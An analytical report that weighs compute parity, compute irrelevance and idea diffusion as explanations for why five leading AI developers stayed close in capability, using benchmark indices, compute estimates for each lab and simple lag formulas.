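# Compute Parity and Compute Irrelevance as Explanations of Close Rivalry Between AI Developers

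## The forecast, the observation and the rival explanations

Five American companies compete to build the most capable general-purpose AI models. OpenAI makes ChatGPT, Google makes Gemini and Anthropic makes Claude. Elon Musk's xAI, which makes Grok, merged with his rocket company SpaceX in February 2026 (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, builds its models in a unit called Meta Superintelligence Labs.

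Training the leading AI models takes enormous numbers of specialised chips, and some forecasters expected the company with the most chips to pull far ahead. For years that did not happen. One explanation is that chips matter less than people thought. Another is that they matter a great deal, but all the leaders had similar amounts. If the first is right, a company that one day has ten times its rivals' chips will gain little from them. If the second is right, it could gain a lot, and we can't predict the outcome from the close race so far.

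### Compute and what it buys

Compute is the computing power that developers use to research, train and run AI models. People use the term for two different quantities and often switch from one to the other in arguments about this topic.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. *Situational Awareness* (Aschenbrenner, 2024), a series of essays by a former OpenAI employee, gives public estimates of about 4 × 10²¹ operations for OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019, 3 × 10²³ for GPT-3 in 2020, and between 8 × 10²⁴ and 4 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4 in 2023. Training compute therefore grew by a factor of several thousand in four years.

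Total compute is all the capacity a developer can use for research, training and serving customers. Developers run a mix of chips from Nvidia, Google, Amazon and others, so a count of chips would mislead. Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, converts each chip's processing performance into H100-equivalents, a unit based on the Nvidia H100, the most widely used top-end AI chip of 2024. The research group Epoch AI puts OpenAI's total compute at about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, and thinks Anthropic had less at the end of 2025 but probably more than a million. Total compute includes chips the developer doesn't own. Anthropic, for example, reports using over one million of Amazon's Trainium2 chips, and in April 2026 it committed more than $100 billion over ten years for up to 5 gigawatts of further capacity.

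Only part of a company's total compute goes into training. Dean estimates that in 2024 OpenAI used about 40% of its compute for training runs, 20% for generating artificial training data, 33% for serving customers and most of the rest for research experiments. So the company with the most chips does not necessarily have the biggest training run.

Then there is algorithmic efficiency, meaning how much capability a developer gets from a given amount of compute. If a new method reaches the same performance with a tenth of the operations, it is worth as much as ten times the chips. Aschenbrenner therefore multiplies the two into a single quantity, effective compute:

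effective compute = compute × algorithmic efficiency

Aschenbrenner estimated that each factor had been growing by about half an order of magnitude a year, or roughly threefold, so effective compute grew about tenfold a year. He counted some gains separately as "unhobbling", such as letting a model reason step by step or use software tools, because they are hard to put on the same scale. This report includes them under algorithmic efficiency because they also raise what a developer gets from its chips.

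### What forecasters expected

The bluntest version of the forecast comes from business and the press. Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (2026) described compute as the currency of the AI race and "most likely to define who wins". A week earlier, OpenAI had sent investors a letter presenting its compute as its advantage over Anthropic. Two widely read forecasts from 2024 and 2025 are more complicated. The difference matters because critics later cited the close race as evidence against a cruder prediction than either forecast contains.

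Aschenbrenner expected a race to build ever larger clusters, the groups of connected chips on which developers train models. The largest would grow from about 10,000 H100-equivalents in 2022 to 100,000 around 2024, a million around 2026 and 100 million around 2030, by which time one cluster would cost over a trillion dollars. Even after artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do any intellectual work a person can) arrives, he wrote, "having the most compute will probably still really matter". He allowed for several players with giant clusters, and for some consolidation towards "a few leading labs", but did not forecast that one company would control the supply of chips.

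Aschenbrenner did predict "more variance between the different labs" in the coming years. He argued that developers had all been doing much the same thing because the best techniques were public until recently, but that the important ideas were now becoming trade secrets. Developers were also running out of internet text to train on, and somebody would have to invent a way around the shortage. A leading developer could get stuck there while another made the breakthrough and raced ahead. On this account, the lead comes from algorithmic efficiency rather than cluster size, and the developer with the biggest cluster could well get stuck.

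*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) presents a best-guess scenario of the near future in which a leader does pull away. The leader is OpenBrain, a company invented to avoid singling out a real one, and its rivals are three to nine months behind. In late 2025 OpenBrain is building the biggest datacenters in the world, while the others spend heavily on their own, hoping to keep pace. OpenBrain sets itself apart by training its models to be good at AI research and using them to develop the next generation. By early 2026 its algorithms are improving 50% faster than they would without AI help, and faster than its competitors' algorithms. The speed-up reaches fourfold in March 2027 and tenfold in June.

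The lag between the leader reaching a level of capability and a follower reaching it hardly changes in this story. In July 2027 the trailing American companies release systems that approach what OpenBrain had in January, so they are still about six months behind. But six months now brings several years' worth of ordinary algorithmic progress, so the gap in capability has become enormous.

OpenBrain owes less of this to having more compute than one might guess. Dean's forecast, a supplement to the scenario, sets out who would hold the world's AI compute. It treats OpenAI as the leader for illustration and counts only the share of Google's and Meta's chips used to develop AGI.

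| Developer | Share of world AI compute, end of 2024 | Forecast share, end of 2027 | Leader's compute as a multiple of this developer's, 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (as leader) | 5% | 20% | – |
| Google | 6% | 16% | 1.25 |
| xAI | 2% | 12% | 1.7 |
| Anthropic | 4% | 11% | 1.8 |
| Meta | 4% | 6% | 3.3 |

The leader's share of compute quadruples, and nearly every other large user's share also rises steeply, at the expense of smaller users. The leader has 25% more compute than Google. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, as Aschenbrenner estimated, that lead equals about five weeks of progress. In the scenario, OpenBrain holds 20% of the world's compute in August 2027, and the only way anyone considers for it to reach 50% is for the US government to seize the trailing companies' datacenters and give them to OpenBrain.

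Compute still matters in *AI 2027*, mostly once AI has taken over the research. By then ideas are easy to generate, but testing them takes a lot of compute. DeepCent, the invented Chinese rival, has about half as much compute as OpenBrain and moves at half its pace, and Kokotajlo and colleagues attribute the slower pace mainly to the compute deficit. So the scenario gives unequal compute a large effect, while forecasting that the top American companies will have fairly similar amounts of compute.

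### The clustering of 2025

On 9 August 2025 David Sacks, then the White House special adviser for AI and crypto, posted that the "Doomer narratives were wrong". Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025) reprinted the post in full and endorsed it. Sacks cited as evidence that the leading models were "clustering around similar performance benchmarks", that companies kept leapfrogging one another with each release, and that models were specialising, some stronger in coding and others in mathematics. Five major American companies were competing at the front. Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) concluded that fears of one model dominating all the others now looked far-fetched.

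Sacks was arguing against rapid take-off, the idea that one model would improve itself so fast that nobody else could catch it. Sacks wrote that leapfrogging "shouldn't be possible if one achieves rapid take-off". That argument is reasonable, but it does not address the separate belief that compute wins races, and Sacks did not discuss in the post how many chips each developer had. Sacks also acknowledged that the race was "highly dynamic so this could change".

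The clustering was weak evidence against *AI 2027*, at least in August 2025. The scenario has rivals only months behind at that stage, and several of them match or beat OpenBrain's previous public model in early 2026. The gap starts to widen when automated research begins to produce gains. Close rivalry in 2025 suggests that no developer had yet turned its own models into a compounding research advantage. It offers little evidence about what would happen once one did, or about what a large difference in compute would do.

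Some of the clustering that Sacks saw may also come from how performance is measured. Most benchmarks report the percentage of questions a model answers correctly, so two developers will both score near 100% given enough time, whatever the true gap between them. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) calls measures with an upper limit "meek" because the scores of stronger and weaker models must converge, however fast they rise. Leapfrogging is harder to explain this way, since a ceiling brings scores closer together but gives no reason for their order to keep changing.

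### Three claims inside one forecast

The popular forecast, that the developer with the most compute will pull away, bundles three claims:

1. More compute gives more capability. Call this the scaling claim.
2. A large and lasting advantage in compute produces a large and lasting lead in capability. This is the decisiveness thesis.
3. Such an advantage will arise among the leading developers. Call this the gap forecast.

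If the decisiveness thesis and the gap forecast were both true, one developer would have pulled away from the others. None did, so at least one of the two claims is false, or was false over the years in question, but the observation alone is not enough to determine which.

Hardly anyone disputes the scaling claim. Aschenbrenner points to trends in which models improve predictably with effective compute over more than fifteen orders of magnitude. Kokotajlo and colleagues attribute about half of normal AI progress to growth in compute. The developers' spending is consistent with this belief but is imperfect evidence for it, because they would buy many chips to serve paying customers even if larger training runs had stopped helping.

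**The parity explanation** drops the gap forecast and keeps the other two claims. On this view, the leaders are close because they have similar compute, so their rivalry has never tested the decisiveness thesis, just as a trial in which every patient took the same dose couldn't show whether a drug works.

Appealing to parity preserves the causal claim, but anyone who predicted a runaway leader must still concede that the forecast failed, because forecasting the race included predicting how much compute each company would have. Dean has little to concede, having forecast a modest gap between the top two from the start. Parity also doesn't support the decisiveness thesis. It means the race between these five companies didn't test the thesis, so evidence for it has to come from elsewhere.

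**The irrelevance explanation** is that, above some minimum, differences in compute have little effect on capability, so the decisiveness thesis is false. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) state this view most clearly in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*. They accept the scaling claim but argue that returns to compute shrink so much that even companies scaling exponentially faster than others "will eventually have little advantage in capabilities".

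That sounds too strong to be true, but a simple version of the mathematics shows how it can work. A language model learns by predicting the next piece of text, and researchers commonly describe its prediction error with a formula of this kind:

error = E + a × C^(−b)

Here C is training compute, E is the error that no amount of compute can remove, and a and b are positive constants. Suppose a follower has compute C and the leader has k times as much. The difference between their errors is

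a × C^(−b) × (1 − k^(−b))

The last bracket is always less than 1, however large k becomes, and C^(−b) shrinks towards zero as the follower's compute grows. So the difference shrinks towards zero as both developers approach the same floor, even if the leader's multiple k keeps rising.

One objection to this argument is that the convergence it predicts is slow. If b is 0.15 and the leader always has ten times the follower's compute, the follower's compute has to grow about a hundredfold, which takes years, before the difference between their errors halves. A second objection is that useful capability may not depend on that difference. In the same example, the ratio between the errors never changes, and the leader's removable error stays 29% below the follower's. Gundlach and colleagues are right if capability follows the difference, but the leader keeps its lead if capability follows the ratio,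 for example because the last few errors are the ones that ruin a week-long project. They defend the difference with evidence from benchmarks, but *Two AI Metrics Diverged* describes benchmarks as measures that are bound to converge. Their model also assumes next-word prediction on a fixed body of text. Developers now do much of their training by setting models tasks and rewarding success, and it is not obvious that the same floor exists there.

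The two explanations differ little when the gap in compute is small. Someone who believes in parity can accept that a 25% advantage, or even a twofold one, makes little difference under ordinary conditions, which is partly why they count the leaders as level. The two sides disagree about a gap of ten times or more that lasts for years. Believers in parity expect such a gap to produce a runaway leader, while those who think compute is irrelevant expect only a short head start. A race among companies with similar compute provides little evidence for choosing between these views.

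A third possibility, **the diffusion explanation**, is that the leaders are close because ideas, staff and model outputs pass quickly between them, which offsets differences in compute. On the parity explanation, the leaders have similar compute. On the irrelevance explanation, capability barely responds to compute at these levels. Diffusion affects algorithmic efficiency, the remaining factor in effective compute, by stopping any developer from keeping a better method to itself for long.

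Copying can also do more than equalize methods. A developer that finds a new technique uses compute on experiments that fail. One that copies the technique avoids most of those experiments and can put the saved compute into training. It can also train on the outputs of a stronger model, which is called distillation, and get part of the leader's work for the price of a subscription. A follower with fewer chips could therefore stay close even if the decisiveness thesis would hold if every developer kept its secrets.

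Diffusion is therefore compatible with either of the other explanations, and the parity explanation arguably needs it, because equal compute does not by itself produce equal models. If algorithmic ideas had become the closely guarded secrets that Aschenbrenner foresaw, the models of five companies with identical chips should have diverged in quality as some companies found better methods and others did not. The parity explanation covers only compute, so something else must explain why no company has a runaway lead in ideas.

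## How close the five developers are in capability and in compute

Whether the race is close depends on how one scores the models. Two widely used scores are Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models independently of their developers. The two indices sometimes differ by months on how far behind a developer is.

### Two ways to turn many tests into one number

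According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, version 5.0.1 of the Intelligence Index is a weighted average of nine tests in four categories (knowledge work, coding, science and general), with each category counting for a quarter of the score. One of the most heavily weighted tests, AA-Briefcase, gives models tasks from business projects lasting several weeks, with thousands of files to read. Other AI models judge the results. Artificial Analysis turns the judgments into a chess-style Elo rating, subtracts 500 and divides by 2,000, so a rating of 1,500 gives a score of 0.5.

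The index has a maximum score, as do the tests it averages. When models approach that maximum, Artificial Analysis introduces harder tests and all the scores fall. The Decoder reported that the top score dropped from 73 to 50 when version 4.0 was introduced in the winter of 2025–26. A score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which version it comes from.

The ECI works more like an IQ test. Epoch AI assumes that each model has some underlying general capability and fits an S-shaped curve to the results of each test:

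expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s × (c − d)))

Here c is the model's capability, d is the test's difficulty, and s sets how steeply scores rise once capability passes difficulty. Epoch estimates them together from the overlap in the tests that different models have taken. A model needs results on only four tests to get a score. Models released years apart can share a scale even if no single test is suitably difficult for both.

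The units are arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. When Epoch launched the index, five points corresponded to roughly a doubling in the length of tasks that models could complete, as measured by the evaluator METR. The scale has no maximum, so the objection that scores with an upper limit must converge applies less to the ECI. The index still needs some tests that the best models find hard, because test scores near 0% or 100% change little with capability.

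### From points to months

A gap in scores can be expressed as a lag, which is the time between the leader first passing the follower's score and the follower reaching it. Meta's Muse Spark came out on 8 April 2026 and has an ECI of 154.6. OpenAI had passed that score on 11 December 2025 with GPT-5.2 Pro, at 154.7, so Meta's lag was just under four months.

A quicker way to estimate the lag is to divide the gap in ECI scores by the rate at which the best score rises. Epoch AI found that this rate has been about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. When Muse Spark came out, the top score was 157.9, which was 3.3 points higher than Muse Spark's and implies a lag of a little under three months. This estimate differs from the one based on dates because the top score rises in jumps, and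 the dates are the better guide where they exist.

Applying the date method to Epoch AI's scores for models released by mid-June 2026 gives this:

| Developer | Best model | Released (2026) | ECI | Lag at release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 April | 161.3 | – |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 9 June | 161.0 | 7 weeks |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 February | 155.1 | 2 weeks |
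| Meta | Muse Spark | 8 April | 154.6 | 4 months |
| xAI | Grok 4.3 | 17 April | 148.9 | 8 months |

These lags are rough estimates. Epoch's interval for Muse Spark runs from 151 to 162, a range of 11 points, which corresponds to more than nine months of progress. The intervals for Google and Meta overlap with those of the leaders, so we can't tell from the scores who was third. Only xAI's interval lies entirely below OpenAI's and Anthropic's.

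A lag also keeps growing until the follower releases something better. Google was two weeks behind in February. By mid-June its best score hadn't improved, and the leaders had passed that score four months earlier.

### From close rivals to two leaders

OpenAI's GPT-4 held the top ECI score for about a year after its release in March 2023. The next longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months.

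A lead measured in points can look very different from one measured in months, as o1 shows. In late 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet were level, at 129 and 130. In December, OpenAI released the full version of o1, a reasoning model, which scored 143. Its 13-point lead equaled about eleven months of progress at the later trend. But Anthropic came within a point of o1 ten weeks after its release with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Google passed it at the end of March 2025.

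When Sacks wrote about clustering in August 2025, GPT-5 scored 150.0, Grok 4 scored 147.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 146.2 and Claude Opus 4.1 scored 144.3. Sacks was right about those four developers, which were within six points of each other, or about five months of progress. Meta is harder to place, partly because it never released Llama 4 Behemoth, the largest model it disclosed training that year.

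The top three looked even closer that winter on the Intelligence Index, where OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 50, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 49 and Gemini 3 Pro scored 48. But the ECI puts Claude Opus 4.5 four points behind GPT-5.2, a gap of about three and a half months. Both indices are reasonable ways to weigh the evidence, so a claim that two developers are "one point apart" deserves some suspicion.

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were still tied in April 2026, until OpenAI moved three points ahead, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is the new leading AI model* (2026). Google then slipped. The table gives each developer's best score in July, from Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026), and in September, on version 4.3 of the index. The tests changed between July and September, so scores are comparable only within a column.

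| Developer | July 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 60 | 53 |
| OpenAI | 59 | 53 |
| xAI | 54 | 42 to 48 |
| Meta | 51 | 48 |
| Google | 50 or less | below xAI |

Artificial Analysis gave exact September scores for Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The range for xAI comes from its place in the Artificial Analysis (2026) ranking, just below Meta and above two Chinese developers, Moonshot and Z.AI, whose best models scored at least 42. Google ranked below all of them.

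xAI's Grok 4.5 scored 54 in July, about eleven weeks after OpenAI passed that level with GPT-5.5 in late April. In April, xAI had been eight months behind on the ECI. Some of the difference between these lags comes from switching indices, but one release can clearly change a follower's position a lot.

By November the five were no longer close. Artificial Analysis gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 65 and put OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts the same two models at the top of the ECI. Meta's Muse Wonder, released in October, scored 44 on the Artificial Analysis index, though that score doesn't cover Meta's stronger version, Muse Wonder Full.

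The gap of 21 points is less dramatic when measured in months. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1* gives that model, Anthropic's best from September, a revised score of 50 on a later version of the index. Claude Fable 5, from June, scored three points lower on version 4.3. If that difference roughly carried over to the later version, Anthropic passed 44 in June, and Meta was about four months behind when it released Muse Wonder, the same lag as in April. The gap grew to 21 points mainly because Anthropic gained about 15 points between September and November.

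The premise that the five developers are close rivals was roughly right in 2025, though Meta was a doubtful case, and it was wrong by late 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI are still in a close race, and the other three are some months behind.

### What distorts the scores

Saturated tests, on which the leaders already get most of the points, make the field look closer than it is, as the fall from 73 to 50 suggests. Tuning models to well-known tests can have the same effect. Epoch acknowledges that such tuning leads it to overestimate some models, and sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, do it more. Private tests reduce this problem, and Artificial Analysis runs one on office software with 657 tasks that developers haven't seen.

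Unreleased models are a bigger problem for this topic, because outsiders can score only the models they can use. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* explains that independent evaluators couldn't test Claude Mythos 5 because Anthropic did not release it to the public. A developer's internal models could be far ahead even if its public models are level with everyone else's. This matters for the decisiveness thesis because in *AI 2027* the leader uses its best models internally to speed up research.

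According to the same article, Fable 5 has safeguards that refuse some requests or pass them to an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. This happened on roughly 8% of tasks when Artificial Analysis tested Fable 5. Part of Anthropic's June score therefore came from the weaker model, so the index probably understated Anthropic's lead.

The cost of each answer also matters when comparing capability. In July, Anthropic's Fable 5 cost $2.75 per task on the Intelligence Index, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cost $1.04 and xAI's Grok 4.5 cost 31 cents. Grok 4.5 scored six points below Fable 5 at about a ninth of the cost. The gap might have been smaller if both models had been run at the same cost per task.

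Grading adds a little noise to the scores. In August, Artificial Analysis (2026) changed which AI models graded some of the answers and updated one test. Most scores moved by less than a point, but Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 gained 2.7 points.

A general index can hide large differences between kinds of work. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* includes a test in which models act as tax advisers and must satisfy at least 95% of a marking scheme. Anthropic came first at 10.8%. Meta's Muse Wonder scored 6%, ahead of xAI's Grok 4.7 at 5%, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 4.8% and Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 3.2%. One tax test shouldn't outweigh nine broader ones, but it is a reason to doubt that the 21-point gap reflects a deficit in every kind of work.

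### How much compute each lab uses

The best public figures for compute come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). They cover each lab's total compute and exclude chips that its parent company uses for other things. The table gives them in millions of H100-equivalents. The 2024 figures come from Epoch AI's accompanying *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026).

| Lab | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | 90% interval, end of 2025 | OpenAI's compute as a multiple of this lab's, end of 2025 |
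|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.39 | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | – |
| Google DeepMind | 0.42 | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | 1.1 |
| Anthropic | 0.21 | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | 1.5 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | 1.8 |
| xAI | 0.20 | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | 2.8 |

At the end of 2024, the lab with the most compute had about twice as much as the lab with the least. A year later the ratio had grown to 2.8, although every lab had at least tripled its compute.

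The quality of the evidence varies a lot between labs. For xAI, Epoch could more or less count the chips. SpaceX has made specific statements about its two data centres near Memphis, Colossus 1 and Colossus 2, which together had about 554,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Epoch added about 60,000 for smaller sites and rented capacity. (A later run of its model gives a slightly higher total, 635,000.)

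OpenAI disclosed that it had 1.9 gigawatts of electrical power at the end of 2025. To convert power into chips, Epoch assumed that OpenAI's chip purchases each year resembled Nvidia's overall sales that year. It then checked the result against OpenAI's reported cloud bill of $16.3 billion, which implies a similar figure of 1.64 million H100-equivalents.

For Anthropic, Epoch relied mainly on a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts. OpenAI had an interest in making its rival look small, so Epoch allowed for a range of 1.0 to 1.9 gigawatts. It estimated that about half of the power went to Amazon's Trainium2 chips, which do less computing per watt than Anthropic's other chips. That gives about 865 H100-equivalents per megawatt, or 1.19 million in total. An Amazon campus in Indiana, built for Anthropic, accounts for about 470,000 of that total.

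One piece of evidence, Anthropic's cloud spending, doesn't fit these estimates well. Anthropic reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2025, only 42% as much as OpenAI, yet the memo puts its power at about three quarters of OpenAI's. Epoch suggests several explanations, such as cheaper chips or a lot of new capacity added late in the year. If these don't explain the gap, Anthropic had less compute than the table shows.

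The figures for Google DeepMind and Meta are the weakest, because each lab shares chips with a parent company that doesn't publish the split. For Meta, Epoch started with 2.31 million H100-equivalents owned and estimated that 74% were in operation. It then guessed that the AI lab got about half of those, a guess it calls "vibe-sy", and that the rest were used to select posts and advertisements for Facebook and Instagram. A small amount of rented capacity brings the lab's total to about a million.

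If the errors in these estimates are independent and roughly lognormal, the 90% ranges are that OpenAI had about 2.1 to 3.8 times as much compute as xAI and about 0.6 to 1.9 times as much as Google DeepMind, so it is unclear whether OpenAI or Google DeepMind had more. The same calculation gives 0.9 to 2.3 times as much as Anthropic, but Epoch is almost certain that OpenAI was well ahead of Anthropic, in part because OpenAI had raised about 50% more money in 2025.

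Epoch AI (2026) bases H100-equivalents on the peak number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform each second, which leaves out memory and the connections between chips. Both matter, especially when a developer is running models for customers. Epoch's estimate of the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while compute measured in operations grew only 2.6-fold. Two labs with equal H100-equivalents could therefore differ quite a bit in how many customers they can serve.

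### Four quantities that people call compute

How close the developers are in compute depends on which quantity is compared, and Google is the best example. There is no parity in ownership, because Google owns far more compute than anyone else. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts its holdings at around 5 million H100-equivalents, about a quarter of the world total. OpenAI and Anthropic own almost no compute and rent it from cloud companies.

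Google DeepMind, the lab that develops Gemini, gets only part of this. Epoch's calculation goes as follows:

1. Google owned about 4.98 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Chips take months to install, so about 69% were running, or 3.42 million.
2. Google has said that about half of its AI compute goes to its cloud business. Epoch guesses that 35% of that half ran Gemini for business customers. Outside companies, including Anthropic, rented much of the rest.
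3. The other half serves Google itself. Epoch guesses that DeepMind's research and consumer products took 57% of it, leaving the remainder for things like search and advertising.
4. Averaging 35% and 57% gives 46%, and 46% of 3.42 million is about 1.58 million.

Google as a whole had nearly three times OpenAI's compute, but DeepMind had slightly less than OpenAI. Google could in principle move more chips to DeepMind, and that option has some value, but it would have to take them from paying customers or from the products that earn most of its money. The models Google had released by the end of 2025 could reflect only the compute DeepMind had already used.

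OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and serving customers in 2025, which left roughly 0.9 million H100-equivalents for research, including training. For DeepMind, Epoch looked at a $16.8 billion line in the 2025 accounts of Alphabet, Google's parent company, that consists mostly of shared AI research. OpenAI spent $19 billion on all its research and development that year. But DeepMind pays less for each unit of compute, because it mainly uses chips that Google designs and doesn't pay an outside cloud company. Epoch thinks DeepMind had something like a million H100-equivalents for research and may well have had more than OpenAI.

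Anthropic also looks closer to OpenAI in research compute. It spent most of its compute budget on research and training in 2025. If the share was 60%, it had about 0.7 million H100-equivalents for research, and OpenAI's advantage was about 1.2 times instead of 1.5. The 60% figure is illustrative, but any share above half narrows the gap. Research compute is arguably more relevant to who builds the best model, though revenue from customers pays for the next round of chips.

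The compute used in a single training run is the hardest to find out, and it can be far out of proportion to a developer's total compute. Epoch has no estimate for recent Gemini models. For two other models from the summer of 2025, its speculative estimates are 5 × 10²⁶ operations for xAI's Grok 4 and 6.6 × 10²⁵ for OpenAI's GPT-5. If these are right, xAI's run used more than seven times as much compute as OpenAI's, although OpenAI had nearly three times as much total compute as xAI by the end of the year.

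This is possible because one training run needs only a small part of a lab's yearly compute. Suppose an H100 runs at 40% of its peak speed for 16-bit arithmetic, or about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. Training GPT-5 would then have taken about 1.9 million H100-days, which OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 could have done in little more than a day. The size of a run therefore reflects a developer's choices more than the compute it had available. In 2024 OpenAI spent most of its research compute on experiments and other work outside the final training runs.

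### What changed in 2026

Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Anthropic's spending is growing about fourfold a year, and OpenAI's about threefold.

OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, an average of $12.5 billion a quarter. At that average, it was outspending Anthropic by about 25% in the third quarter, or somewhat more if its spending rose during the year. In 2025 it spent 2.4 times as much as Anthropic. If both companies' growth rates held, Anthropic would catch up in about a year. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) mentions outside forecasts that each company would have 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of 2026, which would make them roughly level by then.

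Spending is only a rough guide to compute, because prices vary. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for all of Colossus 1, which has about 280,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2. That is $15 billion a year, more than Anthropic's entire 2025 cloud bill, for what may be a modest addition to its compute. Epoch thinks the price may include a large premium.

The deal also took compute away from xAI. SpaceX had about 1.4 million H100-equivalents in mid-2026, of which Epoch thinks about 1.1 million remained for xAI. Google then agreed to rent about 280,000 more from October. Epoch expects Colossus 2 to reach about 1.8 million by early 2027. Subtracting what SpaceX has promised to Google and a smaller customer leaves at most 1.5 million for xAI. Epoch expects OpenAI's compute to at least triple in 2026, which would give it more than 5 million. OpenAI would then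 have about 3.5 times as much compute as xAI, or more, up from 2.8 times.

### Who had parity, and in what

These ratios can also be converted into months. OpenAI's compute grew about 4.5-fold during 2025. If it grew steadily, OpenAI reached DeepMind's year-end total less than a month before DeepMind did. The lag was three months for Anthropic, four and a half for Meta, and about eight for xAI.

These figures closely resemble the ECI lags from the first half of 2026, when Google was two weeks behind, Meta four months and xAI eight. But with only five developers, some resemblance could be due to chance, and it did not last. By July xAI had overtaken both Meta and Google on the Intelligence Index, and by September Google, with about the second most compute at the last count, was behind the other four.

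OpenAI and Google DeepMind were roughly at parity in total compute in use at the end of 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic were further apart, by a factor of 1.5, but the gap narrowed during 2026 as Anthropic's spending caught up. Meta might also have been near parity with these three, since the interval around its estimate is wide. xAI was not, and its position relative to OpenAI is probably getting worse. Nobody outside the companies knows enough about individual training runs to say whether they use equal compute.

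All five developers had similar compute in a looser sense. At the end of 2025, the developer with the most compute had about three times as much as the one with the least, and the top of the uncertainty range was below four times. This is well below the tenfold gap that the parity and irrelevance explanations disagree about.

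## What near-equal compute predicts, and what closeness then proves

A developer with a third of its rival's compute will reach the rival's current level in under ten months if it quadruples its compute every year, as OpenAI has done recently. The rival will have more by then, so the smaller developer will still be behind, but only by months. To judge whether the close race counts against the decisiveness thesis, we need to know how close a race the thesis predicts when compute differs by a factor of up to 2.8.

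### From a compute gap to a lag

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) argue in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* that as training gets cheaper, more developers can afford any given level of performance, but the biggest spender can also train something better still. In their model, the biggest spender therefore reaches each new capability first, and the others follow in order of spending. Their curves are conceptual, so the model predicts this order but not the dates.

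To calculate dates, suppose the leader has r times the follower's compute, and the follower is m times as efficient as the leader. An m of 1 means their methods are equally good, while an m of 0.5 means the follower needs twice as much compute for the same result. The follower's effective compute is m/r times the leader's.

Now let compute grow at a continuous yearly rate g_c and efficiency at g_a. (A continuous rate is the natural logarithm of the yearly multiple, so fourfold growth means g_c = ln 4, or about 1.39.) The follower reaches the leader's present level after L years, where

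(m / r) × e^((g_c + g_a) × L) = 1

and therefore

L = ln(r / m) / (g_c + g_a)

With m = 1, compute growing fourfold a year and no efficiency growth, a compute ratio of 2.8 (roughly OpenAI's advantage over xAI) gives a lag of about nine months. A ratio of 1.5 (roughly OpenAI's advantage over Anthropic) gives three and a half months. If efficiency also grows threefold a year, effective compute grows twelvefold and the lags fall to five months and two months.

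The formula makes some strong assumptions. The first is that capability depends only on effective compute. We use this fairly pure form of the decisiveness thesis because we want to find out what the thesis predicts. The formula also assumes that r and m stay constant, that both developers grow at the same rate, that a new method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale, and that total compute is a fair guide to how much goes into the models. Several of these assumptions are doubtful, and some of them matter.

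### Which growth rates to use

Fourfold growth in compute a year is a reasonable and slightly cautious figure. OpenAI's total compute grew about that fast in both 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI found that training compute for notable models grew four to five times a year up to May 2024. Training compute for the largest models grew about fivefold a year at OpenAI and Google DeepMind and about sevenfold at Meta, though these estimates have wide intervals. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also gives a figure of about fivefold a year for the most compute-intensive models. Faster growth would make the predicted lags even shorter.

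Efficiency is much harder to estimate. The threefold figure comes from Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models*, which found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months. That estimate covers only pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which puts models and benchmarks on a single scale, gives a main estimate of about sixfold a year.

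Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* estimates growth of about tenfold a year once later stages of training are included, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold. The essay acknowledges that this estimate is shaky. One of the underlying papers assumed that every lab has equally good software at any given time, and Parker Whitfill argued that, because of this error, the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower.

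The table shows the predicted lag in months for m = 1 and compute growing fourfold a year.

| Yearly growth in efficiency | Leader has 1.5 times the compute | 2.8 times | 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5 | 8.9 | 19.9 |
| 3-fold | 2.0 | 5.0 | 11.1 |
| 6-fold | 1.5 | 3.9 | 8.7 |
| 10-fold | 1.3 | 3.3 | 7.5 |
| 50-fold | 0.9 | 2.3 | 5.2 |

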